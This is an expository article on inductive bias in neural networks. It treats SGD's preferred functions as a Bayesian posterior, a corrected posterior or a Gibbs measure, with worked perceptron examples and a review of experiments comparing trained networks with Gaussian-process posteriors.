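# Inductive bias in deep learning as a Bayesian posterior, a corrected posterior or a Gibbs measure

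## What an inductive bias is, and how a probability distribution can express it

In machine learning, the inductive bias of a learner is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another when both fit the training data. A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine which function. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient of the loss, estimated on a random batch of the data. Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples. A great many weight settings then fit the examples perfectly but can give different outputs on any other input. Training still tends to find settings that do well on new inputs.

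Researchers have tried to express that tendency as a probability distribution. The simplest candidate is the Bayesian posterior, which takes the networks that random initialization would produce and reweights them by how well they fit the data. Other proposals multiply the posterior by a correction or replace it with a Gibbs measure, a kind of distribution from statistical physics. The definitions need some care because two of them are loose enough to fit almost any experimental result.

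### Why the data leave the function open

No finite set of observations determines a general rule. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two methods. Linear regression assumes that the answer varies linearly with the inputs, while k-nearest neighbours assumes that the answer at a point depends only on the closest training examples, so the two extrapolate differently from the same data. The primer also cites the no free lunch theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm can succeed on all possible problems. An inductive bias is therefore good or bad only relative to some class of problems.

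In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) illustrate inductive bias by fitting a curve to $n$ points with the first $p$ Legendre polynomials, a standard family ordered by degree. There is one best fit if $p<n$, but if $p>n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients give a curve through every point, and gradient descent started from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Which curve this produces depends on how the polynomials are scaled. In the usual convention, the squared size of the degree-$k$ polynomial is $2/(2k+1)$, so a degree-10 component needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large as a constant component of the same size, and gradient descent therefore uses high degrees sparingly. When they changed the scaling, the fits with $p<n$ stayed the same, but the test error of the fits with $p>n$ changed. The preference for low degrees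 comes from the algorithm and the scaling together.

### Training as a random draw

Two runs of the same training procedure on the same data usually produce different functions, because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random. The procedure therefore defines a probability distribution over functions, in which each function's probability is the share of runs that produce it. Roberts and Yaida (2021) note in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that a wide network has a continuum of optimal weight settings, and that the distribution over them depends on the initialization, the algorithm and the algorithm's settings.

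*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}(f|S)$ as the probability that an optimizer ends at function $f$ when it starts from random weights and trains on the set $S$ until it first completes an epoch (one pass through the data) with no training errors. In the paper's experiments, a function is a list of predicted labels on a fixed test set, so two networks that agree on every test input count as the same function. With two classes and 100 test images, there are still $2^{100}$ possible functions, about $10^{30}$.

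$P_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ describes the whole inductive bias of a procedure on a given dataset but doesn't explain it, since the general way to obtain $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ is to run the training many times and tally the results. A theory that explained the bias would have to derive $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ without relying on that tally.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The parameter-function map sends each weight setting $w$ to the function $f_w$ that the network then computes. Many settings give the same function. If the initial weights come from a distribution $\varphi(w)$, the map turns it into a distribution over functions,

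$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[f_w=f]\,\varphi(w)\,dw ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the probability that an untrained network happens to compute $f$. Both $\varphi(w)$ and $P(f)$ go by the name of prior, because they describe the network before any data arrive.

The prior over functions can be very uneven. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved this for the perceptron, a network with one neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its $n$ binary inputs is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero, the number of input patterns labelled 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to $2^n-1$. Far fewer functions have a count near either end of this range than near the middle, so each function with an extreme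 count gets, on average, a larger share of the probability.

When both weights of a two-input perceptron are drawn from the same Gaussian, the prior gives probability 1/4 each to "always 0" and "$x_1$ or $x_2$", and 1/8 each to "$x_1$", "$x_2$", "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" and "$x_2$ and not $x_1$". The other ten Boolean functions of two inputs never occur.

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior:

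$$P(f|S)=\frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} .$$

The likelihood $P(S|f)$ is the probability of the data if $f$ is the true function. For labels without noise, it is 1 if $f$ gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. The marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is then the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues interpret this probability as a measure of the inductive bias towards that data. One can sample the posterior by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that make no training errors.

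Suppose the perceptron has one training example, the input $(1,0)$ with label 1. Three functions fit this example, with prior probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so $P(S)=1/2$ and their posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Mingard and colleagues (2019) point out that an exact Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes entirely from the prior. The prior accounts for the bias of SGD only to the extent that SGD approximates the posterior.

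We can work out the effect of training by hand in this small case. The example has $x_2=0$, so training on it never changes $w_2$. Half of all runs start with $w_1>0$. They already fit the example, so they stop at once, and together they reproduce the posterior. The other half start with $w_1<0$. Small steps raise $w_1$ until it just passes zero, where it is tiny next to $w_2$, so these runs can only end at "$x_1$ or $x_2$" or at "$x_1$ and not $x_2$". If training continues on cross-entropy, a common loss that keeps falling as $w_1$ grows, $w_1$ eventually outgrows $w_2$ in every run.

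| Function | Prior | Posterior | Training, stopped at the first fit | Training continued without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The correction is the factor by which the distribution of trained networks differs from the posterior. For "$x_1$" it is 1/2 under the first stopping rule and 2 under the second, although the prior, the data and the algorithm are the same. A claim about the inductive bias of SGD therefore has to specify at least the stopping rule.

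### Gibbs measures

Most losses are graded, where the likelihood above was all or nothing. Roberts and Yaida connect the two by defining the loss as the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so that $P(S|w)=e^{-L(w)}$. Squared error then corresponds to Gaussian noise on the outputs. The posterior over weights becomes

$$p(w|S)=\frac{e^{-L(w)}\,\varphi(w)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{-L(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

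A Gibbs measure, a form familiar from physics, is a distribution with density $e^{-E(w)/T}/Z$ relative to a reference measure $\mu$, which defines volume in the space of weights. $E$ is the energy and $T$ the temperature, and a lower temperature concentrates the distribution on weights of low energy. The normalizing constant $Z=\int e^{-E/T}d\mu$ is the partition function, and $F=-T\log Z$ is the free energy.

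So the posterior is a Gibbs measure with the prior as reference measure, the loss as energy and $T=1$. Its partition function is the marginal likelihood. If the reference measure is instead ordinary volume in weight space, the energy is $L(w)-\log\varphi(w)$, which for a Gaussian prior means the loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. With a flat prior and the loss $L_n$ averaged over $n$ examples, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The undated notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* treat $1/n$ as the temperature, which falls as $n$ grows.

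A set $A$ of weight settings has a free energy too, $F(A)=-T\log\int_A e^{-E/T}d\mu$, and its probability is $e^{-(F(A)-F)/T}$. Free energy depends on both how low the energy is and how much volume has that low energy, so a wide region of slightly worse weights can be more probable than a narrow region of the best ones. Under the all-or-nothing likelihood, with the prior as reference and $T=1$, the free energy of a fitting function is $-\log P(f)$. In the perceptron, this is 1.39 for "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and 2.08 for each of the other two.

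Gibbs measures also solve an optimization problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(q\|p)=\int q\log(q/p)$ measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from $p$, and is zero only when they are equal. For any $q$,

$$\langle E\rangle_q+T\,D(q\|\mu)=F+T\,D(q\|p),$$

where $p$ is the Gibbs measure and $\langle E\rangle_q$ is the average energy under $q$. The right-hand side is smallest at $q=p$. When $\mu$ is ordinary volume, $D(q\|\mu)$ is the negative entropy, and the statement becomes the one in the blog post *learning distributions I* (2025): the Gibbs measure is the unique minimizer of expected loss plus negative entropy. The post adds a sobering remark, that sampling from this minimizer is no simpler than minimizing the loss in the first place.

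Physics also supplies a process that ends up at a Gibbs measure. Let the weights slide down the energy while noise of equal strength in every direction and at every place shakes them:

$$dw=-\nabla E(w)\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dB_t ,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. This is the Langevin equation. The density $\rho$ of many independent copies changes at the rate $\nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla E+T\nabla\rho)$. Put in $\rho=e^{-E/T}/Z$, and $T\nabla\rho$ equals $-\rho\nabla E$, the two terms cancel, and nothing changes any more. The Gibbs measure relative to ordinary volume is therefore the stationary distribution, the one the process leaves unchanged once it has reached it, provided $Z$ is finite. A computer has to take steps of finite size, which shifts the result slightly, and *learning distributions I* describes a version with correction steps that restore the exact limit.

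SGD differs from this process because the noise from its random batches is not uniform. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (2023) reports that the stationary distribution depends even on whether SGD draws batches with or without replacement.

### How the definitions can be empty

Any probability density $p$ that is positive everywhere is a Gibbs measure. At any temperature $T$, if we define the energy as $E=-T\log p$, then $e^{-E/T}=p$ and $Z=1$.

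Corrected posteriors have the same problem. Suppose training ends at function $f$ with frequency $q(f)$, and $q$ and the posterior $p$ are positive on the same functions. Then $q(f)=p(f)\,r(f)$ with $r=q/p$, and $-\log r$ is the corresponding term in the energy. "SGD samples from a corrected posterior" is therefore true of nearly every training procedure, even one designed to favour the worst function that fits the data. A proposal is informative only if it adds something to this general form, and two tests help show whether it does.

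The first is whether the correction is natural, meaning that it is simple and can be written down without first running the training it describes. *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors* (2022) sets a similar ideal for approximate Bayesian inference, in which a single prior, independent of the observation, should account for the bias of the approximation. The "Gibbs" in its title refers to Gibbs sampling. For trained networks, the analogue would be one factor $r(f)$ that works on every dataset. The odds between two functions would then be the same on any data that both fit.

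The perceptron fails this requirement. After the example $(1,0)$ with label 1, training that stops at the first fit finds "$x_1$" and "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" in the ratio 1 to 3. If the example is instead $(0,1)$ with label 0, which both functions also fit, the same reasoning gives 3 to 1. The posterior odds are even in both cases, so a table that assigns each function a fixed factor cannot produce both ratios. The rule that a weight stops just past zero when it has to change sign does produce both, and applying it requires no training.

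A natural correction must also not be an artefact of the reference measure. For example, a single positive weight with density $e^{-w}$ has energy $w$ at $T=1$, which is lowest at $w=0$. If we describe the same weight by its logarithm $u=\log w$, the density in $u$ is $e^{u}e^{-e^{u}}$ and the energy is $e^{u}-u$, or $w-\log w$, which is lowest at $w=1$. The new term $-\log w$ seems to push the weight away from zero, although the distribution has not changed. The ratio of the trained distribution to the posterior avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. An energy on its own depends on the coordinates, so anyone who interprets one has to state its reference measure.

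The second test is whether the correction accurately predicts results it was not fitted to, such as those for another dataset, architecture or learning rate. Mingard, Rees and colleagues give an example of what passing might look like, though for the uncorrected posterior. On small Boolean problems, they combined the prior over functions with an approximate likelihood and accurately predicted the distribution they measured for networks trained with SGD.

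### Three functions and two distributions

An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Three functions, A, B and C, fit a training set. Their posterior probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and training produces them with frequencies 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 over a very large number of runs.

| Function | Posterior $p$ | Training frequency $q$ | Correction factor $q/p$ | Added energy $-\log(q/p)$ |
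|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The divergence $D(q\|p)$ is $0.75\log 1.25+0.20\log 0.67+0.05\log 0.50$, about 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is small but detectable, since a hundred further runs would typically favour the true frequencies over the posterior by odds of about 170 to 1.

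Multiplying the posterior by the factors in the table necessarily reproduces the frequencies exactly, because three frequencies that add up to one contain two free numbers, and so do three factors once the result has to add up to one. The table therefore restates the experiment's results and gives no information about the next dataset.

A single temperature is a much simpler correction. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) arrive at a tempered posterior for SGD, with additional limits on what SGD can reach. If $-\log p(f)$ is the energy, dividing it by $T$ raises the posterior probability of each of the three functions to the power $1/T$, up to rescaling. Every odds ratio is then raised to the same power. The posterior odds of A against B are 2 and the training odds are 3.75, which requires an exponent of $\log 3.75/\log 2=1.91$. For B against C, the posterior odds are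 3 and the training odds are 4, which requires an exponent of $\log 4/\log 3=1.26$, so no single temperature gives both training odds.

An exponent of about 1.65 comes close, though. It yields 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04, and cuts the divergence from 0.05 to 0.004 nats. A hundred runs would typically favour the true frequencies over these by odds of less than 2 to 1, so a modest experiment would not be enough to detect the error. No exponent can produce the perceptron's true odds of 1 to 3 between "$x_1$" and "$x_1$ and not $x_2$", because the two have equal posterior probability and any exponent leaves them equal.

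## Comparing trained networks with the Bayesian posterior over functions

If training produced each function with exactly its posterior probability, the correction factor would be 1 for every function. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this by estimating two probabilities for the same function $f$ and training set $S$. The first, $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f|S)$, is the share of training runs that end at $f$. The second, $P_{\mathrm{B}}(f|S)$, is the posterior probability of $f$. The more closely the two agree, the more of the inductive bias is already present in the untrained network.

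### Counting functions

A function here is the list of labels a network gives to a small test set, in effect a string of zeros and ones. The test set is small because two networks almost never agree on every possible image, and the frequency of an outcome can be measured only if it recurs. For each experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks from fresh random weights, discarded those that failed to fit the training set in the time allowed, and counted how often each string appeared.

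The small test set is a limitation. Doubling its size roughly squares the number of runs needed for results of the same quality. An experiment that takes a million runs with 100 images would take about $10^{12}$ with 200.

### An infinitely wide network as a stand-in

Estimating the posterior requires a different method because random weights almost never label ten thousand training images correctly. Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If its mean is zero everywhere, the distribution is fully determined by the kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$.

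An untrained network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider. Its output is a sum of the last hidden layer's neuron outputs, each multiplied by its own random weight, and a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian. The match is exact at infinite width, where the architecture and the spread of the initial weights determine the kernel. Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and later work extended it to deep and convolutional networks.

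Gaussians are easy to condition on data. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a test input $x$ and the training inputs, $y$ the vector of training targets and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the assumed noise. The output at $x$ then has

$$\text{mean}=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x,x)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_* .$$

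The same formulas in matrix form give the joint distribution at all 100 test inputs. Mingard and colleagues drew samples from this distribution and converted positive outputs to the label 1 and the rest to 0. They then counted the resulting strings as they had for trained networks, although this calculation involves no training.

This method is used with squared error and targets of $-1$ and $+1$. It conditions on the exact training outputs, which gives more information than the signs used by the all-or-nothing likelihood. Suppose the prior outputs at one training input and one test input have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If we learn only that the training output is positive, the test output is positive with probability 0.86. If we learn that the training output is exactly 1, that probability rises to 0.98. The posterior in the squared-error experiments is therefore somewhat more confident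 than the one that guess and check would sample.

For cross-entropy, Mingard and colleagues did use the all-or-nothing likelihood. That posterior has no exact formula, so they approximated it with a Gaussian using expectation propagation. An error in this approximation looks the same as a correction to the posterior. The cross-entropy results followed the line of equality less closely than the squared-error results, and Mingard and colleagues suspect that the approximation caused this.

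### How well the two distributions agree

Their experiments used four datasets, each reduced to two classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, here sorted into odd and even, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes and shoes. The other two are IMDb film reviews and a small table of ionosphere measurements. Fully connected networks link each neuron to every neuron in the previous layer, convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, and an LSTM reads a text word by word. Adam is a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

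| Data | Network | Training and test examples | Optimizer and loss | Test error after training | Test error of the Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 | 10,000 and 100 | SGD, squared error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 10,000 and 100 | Adam, cross-entropy | 2.25% | – |
| IMDb | LSTM | 45,000 and 50 | Adam, cross-entropy | 4.28% | – |
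| Ionosphere | fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 256 | 301 and 50 | Adam, squared error | 4.59% | 5.41% |

The most precise comparison uses MNIST, with a million SGD training runs and a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior. There are about $10^{30}$ possible functions, but a few tens of them account for 90% of the probability, and they are the same ones in both distributions. For these frequent functions, the two probabilities typically differ by less than a factor of ten. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which carry 99.96% of the posterior's probability and 97.70% of SGD's. SGD's results are spread slightly more widely, since the remaining 2.3% of training runs, about 23,000, ended at functions that never appeared among the million posterior samples.

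Agreement on 913 functions is weaker evidence than 913 independent agreements would be. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are roughly independent in both distributions, so the probability of a function is close to a product of 100 numbers, one for each image. Ten images that could be classified either way are enough to produce $2^{10}=1024$ functions. The experiment mostly confirms that the trained networks and the Gaussian process misclassify the same few difficult images at about the same rates.

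Still, similar error rates don't guarantee this much agreement between two learners. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its test error on the same MNIST task was 1.69%, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD, yet the functions it produced in ten million samples account for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The Gaussian process, which involves no gradient descent, thus matched SGD better than an idealized theory of gradient descent did. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the infinitely small steps may explain the gap.

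The Gaussian process also correctly predicted the effect of changing the architecture. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, lowered the convolutional network's error on Fashion-MNIST from 2.25% to 1.96%. The probability of the best function that training found, which made a single error, rose in both distributions. Nobody had fitted the Gaussian process to trained networks of either kind, so the posterior predicted this effect rather than just describing it.

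The stopping rule mattered little here, although it had a large effect on the perceptron. Mingard and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on MNIST with Adagrad, another variant of SGD, and continued for 64 epochs after reaching zero training error. Agreement with the Bayesian posterior was very similar to that of runs stopped as soon as they reached zero error.

### First-order and second-order effects

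Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior determines the results of SGD "to first order", by which they mean on a logarithmic scale. They call the remaining differences second-order, and these depend on the optimizer and its settings. Adam and Adagrad produced very similar distributions on MNIST, as did two further variants, RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Batch size mattered too. These are the test errors for the fully connected network on MNIST, trained with Adam on cross-entropy:

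| Batch size | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or learning rate, so the correction has to account for every difference in this table. With squared error the trend reverses, and larger batches generalize better. A correction for batch size would therefore have to depend on the loss function.

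Whether these effects are small depends on what one wants to explain. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data would get about half the test images wrong. The difference between 1.13% and 2.67% is minor compared with that 50% error rate, but it matters to someone choosing a batch size, because the error rate more than doubles.

The logarithmic scale can similarly hide large differences. Suppose two functions have posterior probabilities of 0.01 and 0.002, and SGD multiplies the first by 1/5 and the second by 5. Their probabilities swap, yet both remain within a factor of ten of the posterior. The MNIST result therefore shows that the correction is small compared with the enormous range of the posterior, but not that it is close to 1.

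The range is partly an extrapolation. A million runs cannot measure a probability much below one in a million, and nearly all of the $10^{30}$ functions have probabilities far below that. To study them, Mingard and colleagues flipped test labels at random to construct functions with 0 to 100 errors, then estimated each function's posterior probability with expectation propagation. The logarithm of this estimate fell almost linearly with the number of errors. The fall has to be steep, because only 166,751 functions make three errors or fewer, while more than half of all functions make between 47 and 53. There is no such measurement for SGD, and Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that SGD's probabilities follow the same curve.

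### Where the agreement fails, and why it might hold

The uncorrected posterior failed most clearly when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the MNIST training images random labels. Trained networks then misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found carried 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's, so about three in four training runs ended at functions that sampling from the posterior had not found. In this case the posterior is a poor prediction of the training results even to first order.

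Mingard and colleagues explain both the success and the failure in terms of basins of attraction. A function's posterior probability is proportional to the prior volume of the weights that compute it. Its training frequency is the share of starting points from which the optimizer reaches it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the optimizer should also reach the functions with large volumes from many more starting points, whatever its details. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so the optimizer's details matter more. They compare this to evolution, which tends to find first the structures that random sampling would produce most often. That comparison suits their experiments better than a Langevin process would, because most runs stop when they first fit the data, long before reaching any stationary distribution.

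The basin picture is only a heuristic, but the agreement is exact in one simple case. Suppose the output is linear in the weights, $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed vector of features of the input. The weights start as independent Gaussians of equal variance, and gradient descent reduces the squared error to zero. Each step is a linear combination of the training vectors $\phi(x_i)$, so the part of $w$ in their span moves to the only value that fits the data, while the part perpendicular to them keeps its random starting value. Conditioning the prior on an exact fit also fixes the first part at that value and leaves the distribution of the second unchanged, so the trained weights are exact samples from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues credit this result to Matthews and colleagues (2017). Real networks aren't linear in their weights, and their training stops when the signs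 are right, before the outputs reach their targets.

### Changing the prior

If the prior explains why networks generalize, a worse prior should make them generalize worse. Earlier work couldn't test this because the usual networks with ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) keep nearly the same prior whatever the scale of their initial weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) instead uses networks with tanh neurons, whose prior changes with that scale.

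In a tanh network, the spread of the initial weights, $\sigma_w$, determines whether the signals from two different inputs become more or less alike as they pass through the layers. They become more alike when $\sigma_w$ is small (the ordered regime) and less alike when it is large (the chaotic regime). Mingard, Rees and colleagues work out the limit of infinite width, depth and $\sigma_w$ in the *Supplementary Information* to their article. In this limit, the covariance between the outputs for any two different inputs goes to zero, so the labels are independent and equally likely to take either value. Each function on $m$ inputs therefore has prior probability $2^{-m}$, which means the network has no inductive bias.

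The main experiments used Boolean functions of seven variables. Each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the $2^7=128$ possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. The network had ten layers of 40 neurons each and could compute any of them. Mingard and colleagues compared $\sigma_w=1$, which gives a prior similar to that of a ReLU network, with $\sigma_w=8$, which is well into the chaotic regime.

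To say which functions the prior favours, they needed a measure of complexity. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They instead wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, with the inputs in a fixed order, and used a Lempel–Ziv measure based on how many new patterns appear as the string is read from start to end. The alternating string 0101… breaks into only three pieces at any length, while the number of pieces in a random string keeps growing with its length. Other measures, such as the number of operations in the shortest Boolean expression found for a function, correlate well with this one on Boolean data. Mingard and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared such measures on popular image datasets.

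### An exponential preference for simple functions

Algorithmic information theory provides an upper bound for a wide class of maps, including the one from weights to functions:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. The bound doesn't imply any preference by itself, since even a uniform prior satisfies it. Whether a network's prior actually falls exponentially with complexity is something one has to measure, and Mingard and colleagues did so with $10^8$ random draws of the weights. They report that ordinary networks follow roughly $P(f)\propto 2^{-K(f)}$.

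The exponent matters because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. This is close to what they found for $\sigma_w=1$. If the prior fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total probability of functions at a given complexity would grow by a factor of $2^{10}$, about a thousand, for every 100 bits of added complexity. The prior for $\sigma_w=8$ also falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions. By their estimate, it gives the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but random weights still nearly always produce a complex function.

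The difference showed up after each network was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, and tested on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w=1$ made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. It tended to settle on functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic network tended to settle on more complex ones. On very complex targets, both did badly. A preference for simplicity can even hurt performance. In one supplementary experiment, a network did worse than chance on the parity function, whose output depends on whether the number of ones in the input is odd.

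This is better evidence for the role of the prior than a correlation in ordinary networks, because the experimenters changed the prior and the training results changed with it. It isn't conclusive, since a larger $\sigma_w$ also changes the loss surface on which SGD moves, and so affects the optimizer as well as the prior.

### Predicting the result of training

Mingard and colleagues then tried to calculate the distribution of trained networks without training any. Let $\epsilon(f)$ be the fraction of all inputs on which $f$ disagrees with the target. If the $m$ training inputs are independent draws, $f$ fits all of them with probability $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. Averaging Bayes' rule over training sets then gives approximately

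$$\langle P(f|S)\rangle_m\approx\frac{P(f)\,(1-\epsilon(f))^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle_m}.$$

With 128 inputs and $m=64$, the likelihood is approximately 0.61 for a function with one error, 0.08 for one with five errors, and 0.00002 for one with twenty. If the 64 training inputs are all different, the exact values for one and five errors are 0.50 and 0.03.

There are far too many functions to evaluate this one by one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity:

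$$\langle P(K|S)\rangle_m\propto P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\epsilon(K))^m\big\rangle_5 .$$

Here $P(K)$, which depends only on the network, is the prior probability of drawing a function of complexity $K$. The second factor, which depends only on the data, is the average likelihood of the five functions of that complexity with the fewest errors. The search for these five covered every function within five errors of the target and a sample of the others.

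They compared the formula with networks trained by a variant of SGD, using 1,000 combinations of starting weights and training sets. The formula reproduced the main trends for three targets of different complexity, for several training set sizes and for both values of $\sigma_w$. Using only the best function, or the best 50, instead of the best five made little difference. According to the published *Peer Review File*, a referee twice asked for a statistical test of the similarity, and the authors added a set of tests to the supplement.

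This does well on naturalness by the standards of the previous section. The prior comes from random weights, the likelihood from a count of errors, and the correction is 1. Its predictions also hold across several targets and two priors without being fitted to trained networks. But they concern only the distribution over complexity, so the comparison would look the same even if SGD strongly favoured one function over another of equal complexity. The formula also replaces each class of functions with its five best members, which overstates how well a typical member fits, and Mingard and colleagues assume that this doesn't distort the comparison between classes. Calculating the errors requires knowing the target, so one can use the formula to explain how a network learns a known function but not to predict its performance on an unknown one.

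The marginal likelihood $P(S)$, a related quantity that can be calculated without the target, is the probability that random weights fit the training set. It limits the test error through a bound of roughly $P(S)\lesssim e^{-m\epsilon}$. On 10,000 images, for example, a marginal likelihood of $e^{-200}$ would limit the error to about 2%. According to Mingard and colleagues, Valle-Pérez and colleagues calculated this bound from Gaussian processes in 2018 and obtained fairly tight predictions for SGD-trained networks on three image datasets. The bound also predicted the rise in error as more labels were random, even though the trained networks' distribution over functions diverges from the Bayesian posterior under label noise.

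For image data, the 2025 article offers only a qualitative comparison. Raising $\sigma_w$ or adding layers increased the test error on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, a larger $\sigma_w$ also shifted the prior towards functions with more decision boundaries. Calculating the likelihoods would have taken too much computation, so the article has no predicted distribution to compare with the trained networks.

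### Small models and fixed features

One referee of the 2025 article dismissed a network with seven Boolean inputs as "extremely unrealistic". The *Peer Review File* compares it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet that still shows how magnetism arises, and points out that even this network can fit 64 training examples in $2^{64}$ different ways. In an added experiment with 128 Boolean variables, an ordinary network generalized on simple targets, while one with a slightly larger $\sigma_w$ did not generalize at all. These replies answer the worry about size reasonably well, but not the worry that Boolean functions lack whatever structure large networks exploit in images or text.

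Another referee doubted that the first-order question was still open, because the theory of kernel methods already gives the test error of infinitely wide networks in terms of eigenfunctions, the basic patterns that make up a kernel's functions. The error is low when a few eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues are enough to describe the target. The authors replied that such a calculation gives the error but does not explain why the kernel suits the task, which they want to explain by the preference for simplicity. The referee accepted this and recommended publication.

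Feature learning is a more serious problem for the Gaussian process. Training a network of ordinary width changes its features, the quantities that its hidden layers compute from an input. This also changes the correlations between a layer's responses to different inputs. In the infinite-width limit behind the Gaussian process, those correlations keep their initial values, and learning only adjusts how the output combines the existing features. If much of the success of trained networks comes from new features, a posterior without them leaves out part of the explanation.

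Mingard and colleagues answer that infinitely wide networks generalize well even though they could memorize random labels, so feature learning cannot be the main reason networks avoid overfitting. They class it as a second-order effect. In the peer review file, they describe work in progress that measured feature learning. On tasks with $C$ classes, many networks reduced the features of their last hidden layer to $C$ eigenfunctions during training, and others kept more than $C$ but fewer than the layer's width would allow. Networks with fixed features typically generalized slightly worse than either kind, but all three kinds generalized reasonably well.

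The strength of this argument depends on the gap between networks with and without feature learning, which varies with the task. In classifying digits as odd or even, the gap is a fraction of a percentage point. On large datasets, Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be an important part of neural networks' advantage over other methods, and they think that much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases introduced by the optimizer. In the 2023 preprint of the same article, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues went further and called the benefits of feature learning a problem that their methods were unlikely to solve.

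The Gaussian process comparisons also do not show whether a network of ordinary width has the same posterior as an infinitely wide one. Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posteriors of finite networks directly and found larger differences from SGD than those comparisons had suggested.

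## Training by random guessing

Guess and check draws a complete set of weights at random, checks whether the resulting network labels every training example correctly, and draws again if it does not. This samples the posterior of a finite network exactly, so it does not rely on an infinitely wide network being a fair substitute. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) treated guess and check as a training algorithm and compared it with SGD.

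Let $\varphi(A)$ be the prior probability of a set $A$ of weight settings, $V$ the set of settings that fit the training data, and $P(S)=\varphi(V)$. The procedure ends in $A$ at guess $t$ if the first $t-1$ guesses fail and the next one lies in both $A$ and $V$. Adding up over all $t$ gives

$$\sum_{t\ge 1}\big(1-P(S)\big)^{t-1}\varphi(A\cap V)=\frac{\varphi(A\cap V)}{P(S)},$$

which is the prior conditioned on fitting the data. The data affect only the moment at which the guessing stops. No guess depends on a gradient or on an earlier guess, so the optimizer contributes nothing. If SGD starts from the same prior and produces different functions, the difference is due to training, which includes the path through weight space, the loss and the stopping rule.

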